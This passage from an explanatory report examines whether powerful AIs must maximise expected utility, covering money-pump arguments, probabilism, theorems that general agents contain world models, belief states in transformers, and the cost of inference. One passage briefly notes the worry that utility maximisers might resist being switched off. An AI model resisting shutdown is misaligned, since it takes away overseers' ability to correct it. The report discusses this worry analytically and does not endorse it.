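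Both of these simple money pumps work only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent with the fruit knows that the trader will make three offers, each one only if it accepted the previous one. It can then reason backwards from the third offer. If it held the carrot, it would buy the apple and end up with an apple and 97p. It would rather keep the banana and 99p, so it will refuse the carrot. It therefore buys only the banana, paying a penny for something it prefers. A convincing money pump has to work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson tries to construct such pumps.

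### An agent that can't compare its options

Thornley mainly attacks completeness. He describes a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the album's owner doesn't prefer either one. She might be indifferent, as she would be between two pots that each hold ten dollars. If so, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of the pots would make her prefer that pot. If the extra dollar doesn't make her prefer the egg, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

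No single utility function can represent her preferences. If neither the egg nor the album has the higher utility, the two must be equal, and the egg with a dollar must then have a higher utility than the album. So anyone arguing that powerful AIs will maximise expected utility has to show that the AIs' preferences won't have gaps like this. Observing that an agent always chooses something isn't enough, because a person who can't compare two options can still pick one arbitrarily.

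The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such an agent in 1997. Here A is the egg, B is the album, and A-minus is the egg with a one-dollar charge. The woman prefers A to A-minus, but she can't compare B with either. She starts with A and knows she will be offered B for it and then, if she accepts, A-minus for B. Her preferences rule out neither swap. If she makes both, she finishes with A-minus when she could have kept A.

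Her preferences allow this loss but don't push her into it, unlike the cyclic preferences of the agent with the fruit. Thornley observes that she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. When someone offers her A-minus, she has already turned down A, which she likes more, so she keeps the album. This is no sacrifice, because she doesn't prefer A-minus to the album.

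The rule never forces her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can reason backwards from them. Suppose she has turned down A and now has to choose between D and E. She prefers D to E, but the rule excludes D because she likes it less than A. By transitivity, she also likes E less than A. Both options are worse than A, so she would have kept A if she had looked ahead. Thornley concludes that incomplete preferences do not have to lead to dominated strategies, and that the first premise of the exploitation argument is false.

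The rule needed one change. A commenter on Thornley's post imagined an agent that turns down one option for a better gamble and then has bad luck. Suppose the woman gives up a certain $50 for an even chance of $200 or nothing, and she gets nothing. If someone then offers her $49, the original rule makes her refuse, because she likes $49 less than the $50 she turned down. Thornley agreed that the rule should apply only while no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice, which lets her take the $49.

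Some simpler rules don't work. The AI researcher John Wentworth suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. This protects the woman from ending up with A-minus, because she never gives up the egg for the album. But suppose anyone who makes that first swap will then be offered the egg plus a dollar. She still refuses the swap, so her strategy is dominated, because she keeps the plain egg when she could have had the egg plus a dollar.

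Gustafsson rejects rules that depend on the past, because he holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. When the agent chooses between B and A-minus, its earlier chance to have A is then irrelevant, and taking A-minus can't be irrational. Since the two swaps together are irrational, he concludes that the first must be the mistake. From this he derives a general requirement to avoid positions like the one the first swap leads to, and he uses that requirement to build a money pump in which the agent's preferences compel it to take a loss. Thornley replies that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, while the exploitation argument is meant to predict what AIs will do. An AI can let its past choices affect its present ones even if Gustafsson's view counts that as irrational, and it has a good reason to do so if this protects it from losses.

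I find no step in Thornley's case against completeness that a defender can easily reject as a matter of logic.

The argument is weaker as a forecast, because it shows that an agent with gaps can avoid losses but doesn't show that AIs will have gaps.

### What Thornley's critics replied

Some commenters on Thornley's post objected mainly to its title. They pointed out that the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and their successors exist and have plenty to do with coherence. Thornley answered that readers may use the phrase "coherence theorem" as they like, but that none of these results links failing to maximise expected utility with following dominated strategies. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that the undominated policies are the ones that maximise expected utility under some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.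 Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's credences, not its preferences.

A more substantial objection was that decision theory is about behaviour, and an agent that remembers what it has turned down may come to behave as if it had complete preferences, even if it doesn't. This is partly right. Once the woman has turned down the album for the egg, she will no longer trade the egg for anything worse than the album. But she may still be unable to compare the egg with a slightly better album. Another commenter worked out that her preferences would look complete only after a very wide variety of past choices, which could take a very long time or never happen. Bales suspects that the case for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI behaves, though he doesn't argue the point at length.

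One critic, apparently Yudkowsky, asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that avoids dominated strategies but that nobody could view as maximising expected utility. He counted passing up free money as a loss too. Thornley offered an agent, as powerful as anyone likes, with a preferential gap between two options. Someone else noted that such an agent needn't pass up free money, since a person who can't compare an apple with a banana can still swap her apple for a banana and $10,000. These answers show that such an agent is possible. Another commenter suggested reasons to expect one: complete preferences might take too much computation, an AI might copy humans' incomplete preferences, or developers might train it to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

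The critics also noticed that incomplete preferences can keep much of the structure of expected utility. Suppose an agent has two utility functions and prefers one option to another only when both functions rank it higher. One function gives the egg 10 and the album 5, and the other gives the egg 5 and the album 10. If a dollar adds 0.1 on both, then both functions rank the egg above the egg with a one-dollar charge, but they rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, even with a dollar added to either. These are exactly the woman's preferences. Thornley agreed that a conjecture along these lines resembles a known theorem. A powerful AI with gaps in its preferences might therefore act like a committee of expected utility maximisers, which is less predictable than a single maximiser but far from arbitrary.

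Thornley made a limited concession about transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but can't compare A with C. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up two pennies poorer than if it had taken A at the start. An agent that knows the offers in advance can foresee this loss, so it takes A. But Thornley said in the comments that he had become less sure that AIs would know their future trades. If they don't, he said, there may be a reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

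### Continuity, and what survives without it

Bales finds a different gap in the first premise. Thornley describes Gustafsson's book as offering money pumps for all four axioms, but Bales argues that the one for continuity doesn't produce a sure loss. An AI that violates continuity might regard some disaster as so bad that it won't accept any risk of it, however small. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, a 1% risk or a one-in-a-billion risk. Each penny reduces the chance of something the AI wants to avoid, though paying it may look foolish.

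An AI could easily treat some outcomes as infinitely good or bad. Bales gives the example of a system built to promote wellbeing that counts suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, and so treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A swindler might try to get £100 from it by promising an infinite benefit. The AI wouldn't be easy to swindle, though, because it would still have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether the £100 would do more for its infinite goals elsewhere.

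Losing continuity weakens the overall argument only to a limited extent, because mathematicians have models of agents that satisfy the other three axioms. Such an agent can, for example, compare options on one scale and use a second only to break ties. Losing completeness matters more because, as Thornley reports, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it.

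### Whether powerful AIs will avoid sure losses

The second premise is a prediction about engineering. Developers work hard to make AI systems competent, keep the ones that do well, and increasingly use AI to help. If exploitability makes a system less competent, this work should remove it. Bales accepts that the work will tend to make systems less exploitable but doubts that it will remove exploitability entirely.

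Successful organisations suggest that a powerful agent may not need consistent preferences. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob vote for X over Y, Bob and Carol for Y over Z, and Carol and Alice for Z over X. Each member has consistent preferences, but the board's are circular, like those of the agent with the fruit. Companies face fierce competition and many still decide by majority vote, presumably because the problem seldom does them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales admits that such evidence is only suggestive. A board is also a poor model of an AI shaped by a single training process.

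His main argument weighs the harm that inconsistency does against the effort of removing it. Consistency takes computation, and an inconsistency does harm only when something exposes it. To exploit it on purpose, an adversary must know about the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. Most exploitation in real life works differently. Fraudsters lie, employers with economic power impose bad terms, and well-informed investors profit from ignorant ones. An AI with perfectly consistent preferences would be just as open to this, so developers might do better to teach an AI about fraud or financial markets than to remove every inconsistency.

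An AI might even have a reason to leave an inconsistency in place. Suppose it is designing a successor and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it has to drop one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

Bales concludes that the downsides of complete immunity to exploitation would probably outweigh the benefits. He expects only that AIs will come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations that they often meet or in which someone is likely to exploit them. An AI that deals mostly with people might become immune to exploitation by people but remain exploitable in ways that only another AI could discover.

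### The objection that the conclusion is empty

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion might not predict anything. For example, the agent that swapped its apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple paid a penny each time. Bales points out that we can still describe it as maximising expected utility if we suppose that it values a banana at the first step more than an apple at the first step, a carrot at the second step more than a banana at the second step, and an apple at the third step more than a carrot at the third step. These preferences don't form a circle, and each swap gave the agent what it preferred.

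The same method works for any behaviour. *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior*, a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, made this objection well known. One of his examples is a robot that does nothing but twitch. If the exact history in which it makes those twitches has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, the robot perfectly maximises expected utility. Yet it wouldn't gather resources, resist being switched off or do anything else that makes people worry about powerful maximisers.

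The exploitation argument therefore faces a dilemma. If utility functions can be defined over whole histories, every agent maximises expected utility, so the conclusion is trivially true. If they can be defined only over certain things, such as how much fruit and money the agent ends up with, the conclusion rules out some behaviour, but someone has to show that the AI cares about those things. Thornley makes a related point in reply to the critics who wanted to talk only about behaviour. An agent that keeps paying to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades, so we can't use the argument to predict what an agent will do until we specify which it cares about.

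Defenders can reply that the theorems were always about agents that already have goals in the ordinary sense. If an AI is trying to bring about certain results in the world, expected utility is the right way to model how it weighs risks and trade-offs. Omohundro's argument also begins with "goal-seeking systems". This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the original ambition, and defenders then need another reason to expect an AI to have goals. Training is an obvious candidate. A developer who scores a system on its results will give low marks to one that runs in circles, so training will tend to remove the preferences that make it do so. That argument is sensible, but it depends on how developers train AI, and it is only as strong as the connection between their scores and the system's real goals.

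The research group AI Impacts offers another reply in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Whether an agent is consistent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on preferences an observer might invent to make its behaviour look consistent. If the agent with the fruit really does care about fruit and money, it is losing money for nothing and has a reason to change. This reply works for agents that have definite preferences. It also makes the claim partly about what goes on inside the machine, so testing it requires a way to find out what an AI really wants.

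Bales suggests making the conclusion informative again by limiting which utility functions we attribute to AIs. We might do this by studying how current systems behave or by arguing that capable agents will tend to have fairly simple goals. But he notes that once we know roughly what an AI wants, our predictions may rest mostly on that knowledge, and the claim that it maximises expected utility may add little.

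### Pressure towards coherence

A more defensible version of the argument says only that the possibility of loss gives an agent an incentive to become more coherent, as Katja Grace argues in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page that AI Impacts labels as provisional. This incentive can change the agent from within only if four conditions hold. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which is difficult if it lies in the relations between thousands of preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to be worth dealing with. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to change, instead of concluding that losing the money was fine because it approved of each trade. And it must be able to alter its own preferences. Developers can also change the agent from outside, but they would mostly be trying to give it the preferences they want,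 so any gain in coherence would be a by-product.

Grace expects agents under this pressure to become more consistent versions of what they already were. Her example is a creature that is indifferent about whether to trade any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen for a red one. Once its preferences are consistent, it will probably value a red ball at about twelve blue ones. It is very unlikely to develop a desire to ride a dolphin, or to want the exact sequence of trades it happened to make. She gives the same answer to the example of the twitching robot. Such an agent is logically possible, but a system that starts out pursuing money, points or clicks is unlikely to turn into one by becoming more coherent.

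She also expects more coherent agents to pursue their goals more forcefully, because they waste less. A company that goes through three chief executives with different plans will spend much of its effort undoing its own work. If the same holds for AI, a system with roughly consistent goals will pursue them more effectively as the remaining conflicts disappear. This would make a well-chosen goal more useful and a badly chosen one more dangerous, but the pressure toward coherence does not determine which goal the system has.

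The prediction is harder to defend when preferences are incomplete. An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losses by filling them in or by following Thornley's rule, which requires it to remember what it has turned down, as one of his commenters pointed out. Pressure to avoid losses could lead to either result, depending on which is less demanding, so even strong pressure would not guarantee that AIs end up with a single utility function.

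Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward consistency is. AI Impacts says it may often be too weak to matter. If it is strong, more capable systems should make fewer inconsistent choices, especially where mistakes lead to large losses. A survey that offered a language model thousands of imaginary options would therefore be a weak test of this prediction, because the model would never have lost anything by choosing badly among them. A better test would follow the same systems through repeated decisions with real losses.

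## Whether a powerful agent must have probabilistic beliefs and a model of the world

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes the probabilities in its lotteries as given. Anyone who expects a powerful AI to maximise expected utility therefore needs a separate reason to think that its beliefs will obey the laws of probability. Philosophers and statisticians have offered several. More recently, computer scientists have tried to prove that an agent can't succeed at enough different tasks without a world model, an internal representation that can predict the results of its actions.

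### Arguments that beliefs should be probabilities

Suppose a walker has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker offers her two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. Her credences make each ticket worth $0.60 to her, so she buys both for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. If her credences were both 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her for $0.80 and collect $1. He can guarantee a profit unless the two credences add up to 1.

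The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and reports a long debate about whether a cogent version exists. One difficulty is the behavioural reading of belief, which a supplement in the encyclopedia uses in its example. On that reading, a credence of 0.6 is a willingness to pay $0.60 for a $1 ticket, but a person who dislikes gambling can have the credence without the willingness. The argument also assumes that the walker judges each ticket separately. If she considers both together, she can see that she would pay $1.20 for a sure return of $1, and she can refuse without changing her mind about the weather.

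In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published an argument that involves no bets, which Richard Pettigrew and others have since developed. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if it is false. One measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, squares each credence's gap from that value and adds up the results. Whether it rains or stays dry, one of the walker's gaps is 0.4 and the other is 0.6, so she scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each possibility she would score 0.5 either way, and so be more accurate whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* presents this as an argument from dominance, like the arguments about money pumps. For a suitable measure, any credences that break the laws of probability have a rival that is more accurate whatever happens, while no such rival exists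 for credences that obey the laws.

The argument depends on how accuracy is measured. If we added up the gaps without squaring them, every pair of credences would have scores that total 2 across the two kinds of weather, so no pair could beat another in both. Defenders need a reason to rule that measure out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes several sets of conditions on measures, some of which single out the Brier score. Others allow a wider family, the strictly proper scoring rules, under which a person whose credences are probabilities always expects her own credences to score best. Adding up unsquared gaps is not a strictly proper rule, because someone 60% sure of rain would expect a better score if she were certain of it. The argument also assumes that accuracy is what fundamentally makes credences good,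 which a developer who cares only about what a system achieves has no obvious reason to accept.

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, is about achievement. It concerns decision rules, which specify what to do after each possible observation. The walker from the start of the report can follow four such rules. With her original utilities, and dark clouds on 70% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones, the rules have these expected utilities:

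| Rule | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Never take it | 0 | 10 |
| Take it only under dark clouds | 3.5 | 9 |
| Take it only under clear skies | 1.5 | 6 |

The last rule is dominated, since following the clouds does better in both kinds of weather. Each of the other three is best for some starting credence in rain. Never taking the umbrella is best below about 0.22, following the clouds is best from there to about 0.73, and always taking it is best above that. Wald proved the general result that, under certain conditions, every undominated rule maximises expected utility for some set of starting credences.

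In the simplest version of the theorem, there are finitely many possible states of the world, the utilities are fixed, and the probability of each observation in each state is known. The agent may choose among rules at random, because some rules are dominated only by a mixture of two others. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further technical conditions, and some undominated rules are only limits of rules that maximise expected utility.

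None of this shows that a successful agent must store or compute probabilities. A walker whose grandmother taught her to take an umbrella when the clouds are dark follows an undominated rule. Her choices fit any starting credence between 0.22 and 0.73, but she doesn't need to have a number in mind. The Dutch book argument concerns the prices at which an agent would bet, and the accuracy argument assumes that the agent already has credences, so an AI without credences could ignore both.

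### Causal models from adapting to change

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem" in 1970. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) point out that it proves only that some best regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. People often quote the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, but a device that does the same thing in every state could meet the theorem's description. Richens and Everitt's paper, from Google DeepMind, instead derives a model from an agent's ability to cope with changes in its environment.

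The model is causal, which means that it predicts the effects of interventions as well as correlations. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. Someone who knew only how often low readings and rain occur together couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision. The agent observes some of the variables that describe its environment, and its utility depends on its decision and on some of these variables. They assume that the decision doesn't change the variables that matter to its utility, just as taking an umbrella doesn't change the weather, and that the best decision depends on how those variables behave. They then intervene on the environment. An intervention can fix a variable at some value or shift it by some amount, and random mixtures of interventions are also allowed. They tell the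 agent which intervention has occurred, and it must choose well without further training.

Their theorem covers almost all decision problems of this kind, except for finely tuned cases. If the agent chooses optimally under every such mixture, its choices determine the complete causal model of the variables that influence its utility, including ones it never observes. If its expected utility falls slightly short of the best possible, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good decisions.

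To extract an agent's beliefs, we find the mixture at which its decision changes. With the walker's utilities, she should take the umbrella once the chance of rain passes 0.5. To find the chance she expects on an ordinary day, we can offer her days on which a machine forces rain with some probability. Suppose she leaves the umbrella at home until that probability reaches 0.375. If p is the chance of rain she expects on an ordinary day, then 0.375 + 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p is 0.2. We could repeat the test on days when someone has pushed the barometer down. If she still switches at 0.375, she doesn't treat the barometer as a cause of rain.

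The theorem applies to any agent that is this adaptable, including a person. Richens and Everitt describe a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to make good decisions from the first day she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. Richens and Everitt also tested the method by recovering causal models from imperfect policies in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with only two hidden variables that had two possible values each.

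The result assumes an agent that copes with every possible intervention on every relevant variable, which no doctor or known AI does. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. That seems likely, but it means that a real system's adaptability is evidence only that it models the parts of the world in which it has proved adaptable.

### World models from pursuing many goals

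The following year, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), a larger group at Google DeepMind, considered changes in the goal instead of changes in the environment. In *General agents contain world models*, they set out to show that an agent cannot gain general ability just by reacting to what it senses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an intelligent machine could work this way, because the world is its own best model.

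The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action taken in a given state leads to each of the other states with a probability that never changes. A world model has to contain these transition probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

Richens and colleagues define a goal as either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. Each sub-goal must be reached now, at the next step or eventually. For example, a robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth up to n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. They make no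 assumptions about the agent's training, its design or the consistency of its preferences, but for simplicity they assume that it never acts at random.

They prove that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.2, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of depth 101 gives an estimate within 0.06 of the truth. Raising the failure rate to 50% only widens the margin to 0.08, while raising the depth to 1,001 narrows it to 0.02. An agent with long goals must therefore have an accurate model even if it often fails. But for a rare event with a probability of 0.001, the first agent's margin is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so the agent could be as competent as the theorem requires and still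 not know that the event is possible.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how often a robot's grip succeeds. We tell it to press either a left or a right button and then try the grip ten times. If it pressed left, it achieves its goal when at most r grips succeed, and if it pressed right, when more than r do. We ask which button it would press when r is 0, then 1, then 2 and so on. A perfect agent will choose right while r is low and switch to left once "at most r" becomes the more likely result. If it switches at 3, we can infer, without counting any grips, that the chance of a successful grip must be between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 attempts and a switch at 30, the range is only about 0.01 wide.

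This is why the length of goals matters. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its action can be optimal even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy. The need for a world model comes from having to combine many steps.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could achieve deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound on the recovered model's error. Even so, the model's average error was low when the agent's average failure rate was low, and the error shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem gives for competent agents.

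### Chance, hidden facts and narrower aims

Several papers in 2026 relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that act at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot that tosses a coin to choose its button and then tries its best will achieve its goal half the time, whatever r is. Its failure rate never exceeds one half on these goals, yet we learn nothing about r from its choice of button. Below that limit, the agent has to favour the likelier side whenever the difference is large enough, and the error again shrinks towards zero as goals get longer. Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment, and to agents that can manage only a much smaller set of goals.

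When part of the world is hidden, an agent needs memory as well as knowledge of how the world works. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies this using bets on what the agent would observe after a given series of actions. Suppose two different pasts lead to the same present observation, but an event has a 90% chance of happening after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two pasts must bet the same way after both, so it will win 90% of the time after one but only 10% after the other, where the opposite bet would have won 90%. An agent that does well on average across such bets must therefore distinguish most such pairs of pasts. Nayebi requires only good average performance, which is a more realistic standard than a guarantee for every goal.

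Nayebi also proves that perfect betting at even odds doesn't generally determine an agent's probabilities. Such a bet shows only that the agent believes, in effect, that the event has a better than even chance, so an agent with a credence of 0.6 places the same bet as one with 0.9. To recover the probabilities, we have to offer the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with various known chances of winning. If it prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, its probability lies between 70% and 80%. The bookmaker's prices work in much the same way. An agent can therefore do well at yes-or-no tasks without keeping exact probabilities, but it has to track them more closely when its tasks involve fine comparisons of risk.

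An agent with a single aim needs even less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much someone who knows nothing about an environment would learn about it from being told which policy collects the most of one kind of reward. With n states and m actions, the answer is exactly n × log m bits. For an environment the size of the one in the 2025 experiment, that is about 46 bits, just enough to specify one of five actions for each of 20 states. A full world model would have to specify 1,900 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues also object that the goals in the 2025 theorem feel unnatural. The objection has some force, because the goals were chosen so that success at them would reveal the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues can reply that their proof uses only a small set of simple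 goals, and that an agent with truly general abilities should manage those too.

In practice a partial model may even be better than a full one. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents able to carry out a range of spoken or written instructions must have a model of the parts of the world relevant to those instructions. In its experiments, language models were used to plan for a simulated robot arm that moves blocks on a table. When the planner considered only actions that were likely to work in the current situation, it had fewer possibilities to search and earned higher rewards than when it used a full world model. But this depended on judging correctly which actions would work. In a test of stacking three blocks with a perfect simulator, mistakes in that judgement led to catastrophic failures when the planner had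 little time to search.

### What a model in the policy amounts to

The theorems show that a capable agent's responses contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the agent uses the model to plan. A giant lookup table would also satisfy their assumptions, and their method would extract a world model from it, though no one could store such a table. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. An agent with limited memory must compress its responses to all those goals, and the transition probabilities are a very compact way to do so. This makes an internal model likely in a powerful AI but doesn't determine the model's form.

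The environments are also much simpler than the real world. The 2025 setting assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. A robot can always try its grip again and can never permanently break the machine. Real environments also have far too many states to list, and their rules can change. Richens and colleagues suggest that these difficulties would make general competence harder. If so, they limit what any agent can do, but they don't show how good a model a successful agent must have.

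None of these results bears on whether an AI's preferences are consistent. In the 2025 theorem, the agent pursues whichever goal it is given, and it may have no preferences among those goals or circular ones. The theorems therefore support the claim that a powerful AI will have something like accurate beliefs, but they neither support nor undermine the claim that it will have a single utility function. They also concern beliefs that match the world, and beliefs can be coherent without doing so. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with the representation theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage, which attributes beliefs and utilities to any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, whether or not it has learned anything about its environment.

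### Belief states inside trained networks

Researchers have to look inside real systems to find out whether they have such representations. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this with small transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. They trained them to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between a few hidden states and emit symbols as they do.

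One machine in the paper shows what prediction involves. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each position in the cycle a credence of 1/3. If the first digit she sees is a 1, it was either the regular 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1, and the regular 1 is twice as likely. Her credence is now 2/3 that a random digit comes next and 1/3 that the regular 0 does. If she then sees another 1, it must be the random digit, so she knows where the machine is in its cycle. Her credences at each moment make up her belief state, and Bayes' rule determines how each new digit changes it.

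For the main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a machine with three hidden states and three symbols. An observer's belief state is then a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. The points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity, 64 numbers for each position in a sequence, and used linear regression to look for a combination of those numbers that matched the ideal observer's credences. They found one, and plotting it reproduced the fractal.

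A regression can find patterns that aren't really there, so they ran several controls. The pattern appeared gradually during training. It was still there when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Shai and colleagues used a second machine to test whether the networks represented more than the next symbol. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An ideal observer has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for later ones. The network distinguished these states. Distances between its internal representations closely followed distances between the ideal belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and followed distances between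 the next-bit forecasts much less closely (0.31). For this machine, the whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the network's layers. They explain that a predictor has to keep belief states distinct even when their next-bit forecasts match, because the differences will affect its later forecasts.

Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the networks contain a mechanism that carries out Bayes' rule, so the experiments don't show how the networks update their beliefs. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states in this simple linear form. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require that form, although ordinary training produced it. They cite another project that found the same patterns in recurrent networks, an older design.

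Better evidence that a network uses such a representation comes from the board game Othello. Richens and Everitt describe work from 2022 in which researchers found a representation of the board inside a language model trained only to predict legal moves. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. Shai and colleagues observe that in a game where both players see everything, knowing the board is the same as having the right belief state.

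All these systems are much simpler than frontier models. The hidden machines had three to five states and two or three symbols, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens and learns from text about almost everything. Nobody can compute the ideal belief states for such text, so researchers can't check a large model against them in the same way. The belief states would also have more dimensions than the model's internal activity. If a frontier model represents them at all, it must compress them, and Shai and colleagues regard it as an open question what it keeps and discards.

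## Limited computation and the cost of being rational

A frontier model has limited memory, so it has to compress its beliefs, and it has limited time to use them. AIXI has unlimited time, and the exploitation argument treats consistency as if it took no computation. For real agents, every calculation takes time and computing power, and some of the calculations that ideal rationality requires are far too long for any computer.

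### Why exact inference is intractable

Suppose a doctor wants to reason about 30 conditions, some of them symptoms and some diseases, each of which a patient either has or lacks. There are about a billion possible combinations, and a complete set of credences would need a number for each. A Bayesian network can store the same information with far fewer numbers. It has an arrow from each condition to the ones that depend directly on it, and it stores the probability of each condition given each combination of the conditions that point to it. If at most three point to any one condition, each condition needs no more than eight numbers, and the whole network needs at most 240.

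Beliefs that can be stored compactly can still be very hard to calculate with. Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. A method that did this quickly for every network would also quickly solve a huge family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

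The reason is that a network can encode one of these puzzles, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Imagine a host with three possible guests, Ann, Bob and Cat. Ann or Bob must come, Bob or Cat must come, and Ann and Cat can't both come. We can build a network in which a fair coin decides whether each guest comes and a final node is true only if all the conditions hold. Three of the eight possible guest lists are acceptable, so the final node has a 3/8 probability of being true. Calculating that probability tells us whether an acceptable list exists. With 100 guests, there are about 10^30 possible lists. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that the worst-case time for exact inference on an unrestricted network grows exponentially with the network's size.

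Approximation doesn't solve the problem in general. Huggins reports that Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing an answer within a fixed margin of the truth is also NP-hard. In 1997 they found an efficient randomised method for networks whose probabilities are not too extreme. The host's puzzle is hard partly because each condition definitely holds or fails, whereas many real influences, such as a disease's effect on a symptom, are uncertain. Exact inference is also fast for some special classes of network.

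Cooper's theorem is therefore compatible with an AI that reasons very well about the problems it meets, but it makes implausible a machine that finds exactly the right credences for every problem anyone could set. Better hardware helps surprisingly little. If each extra guest doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more guests.

### Thinking as an expense

Thinking takes time, which an agent has to budget. Suppose it can find the best plan, worth 100, in 50 minutes, or a rough plan, worth 90, in 2 minutes. If each minute of thinking lowers the value by 1, the best plan nets 100 − 50 = 50 and the rough plan nets 90 − 2 = 88. An agent that insists on the best plan ends up much worse off by its own standards.

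Which plan is better depends on how much each minute of computing reduces a plan's value and how fast the computer runs. If each minute subtracted only 0.1, the best plan would net 95 and the rough one 89.8. If each minute still subtracted 1 but the computer ran five times as fast, the best plan would net 90 and the rough one 89.6. More computing power can thus bring an agent closer to ideal choices, at least on problems where the work doesn't grow exponentially.

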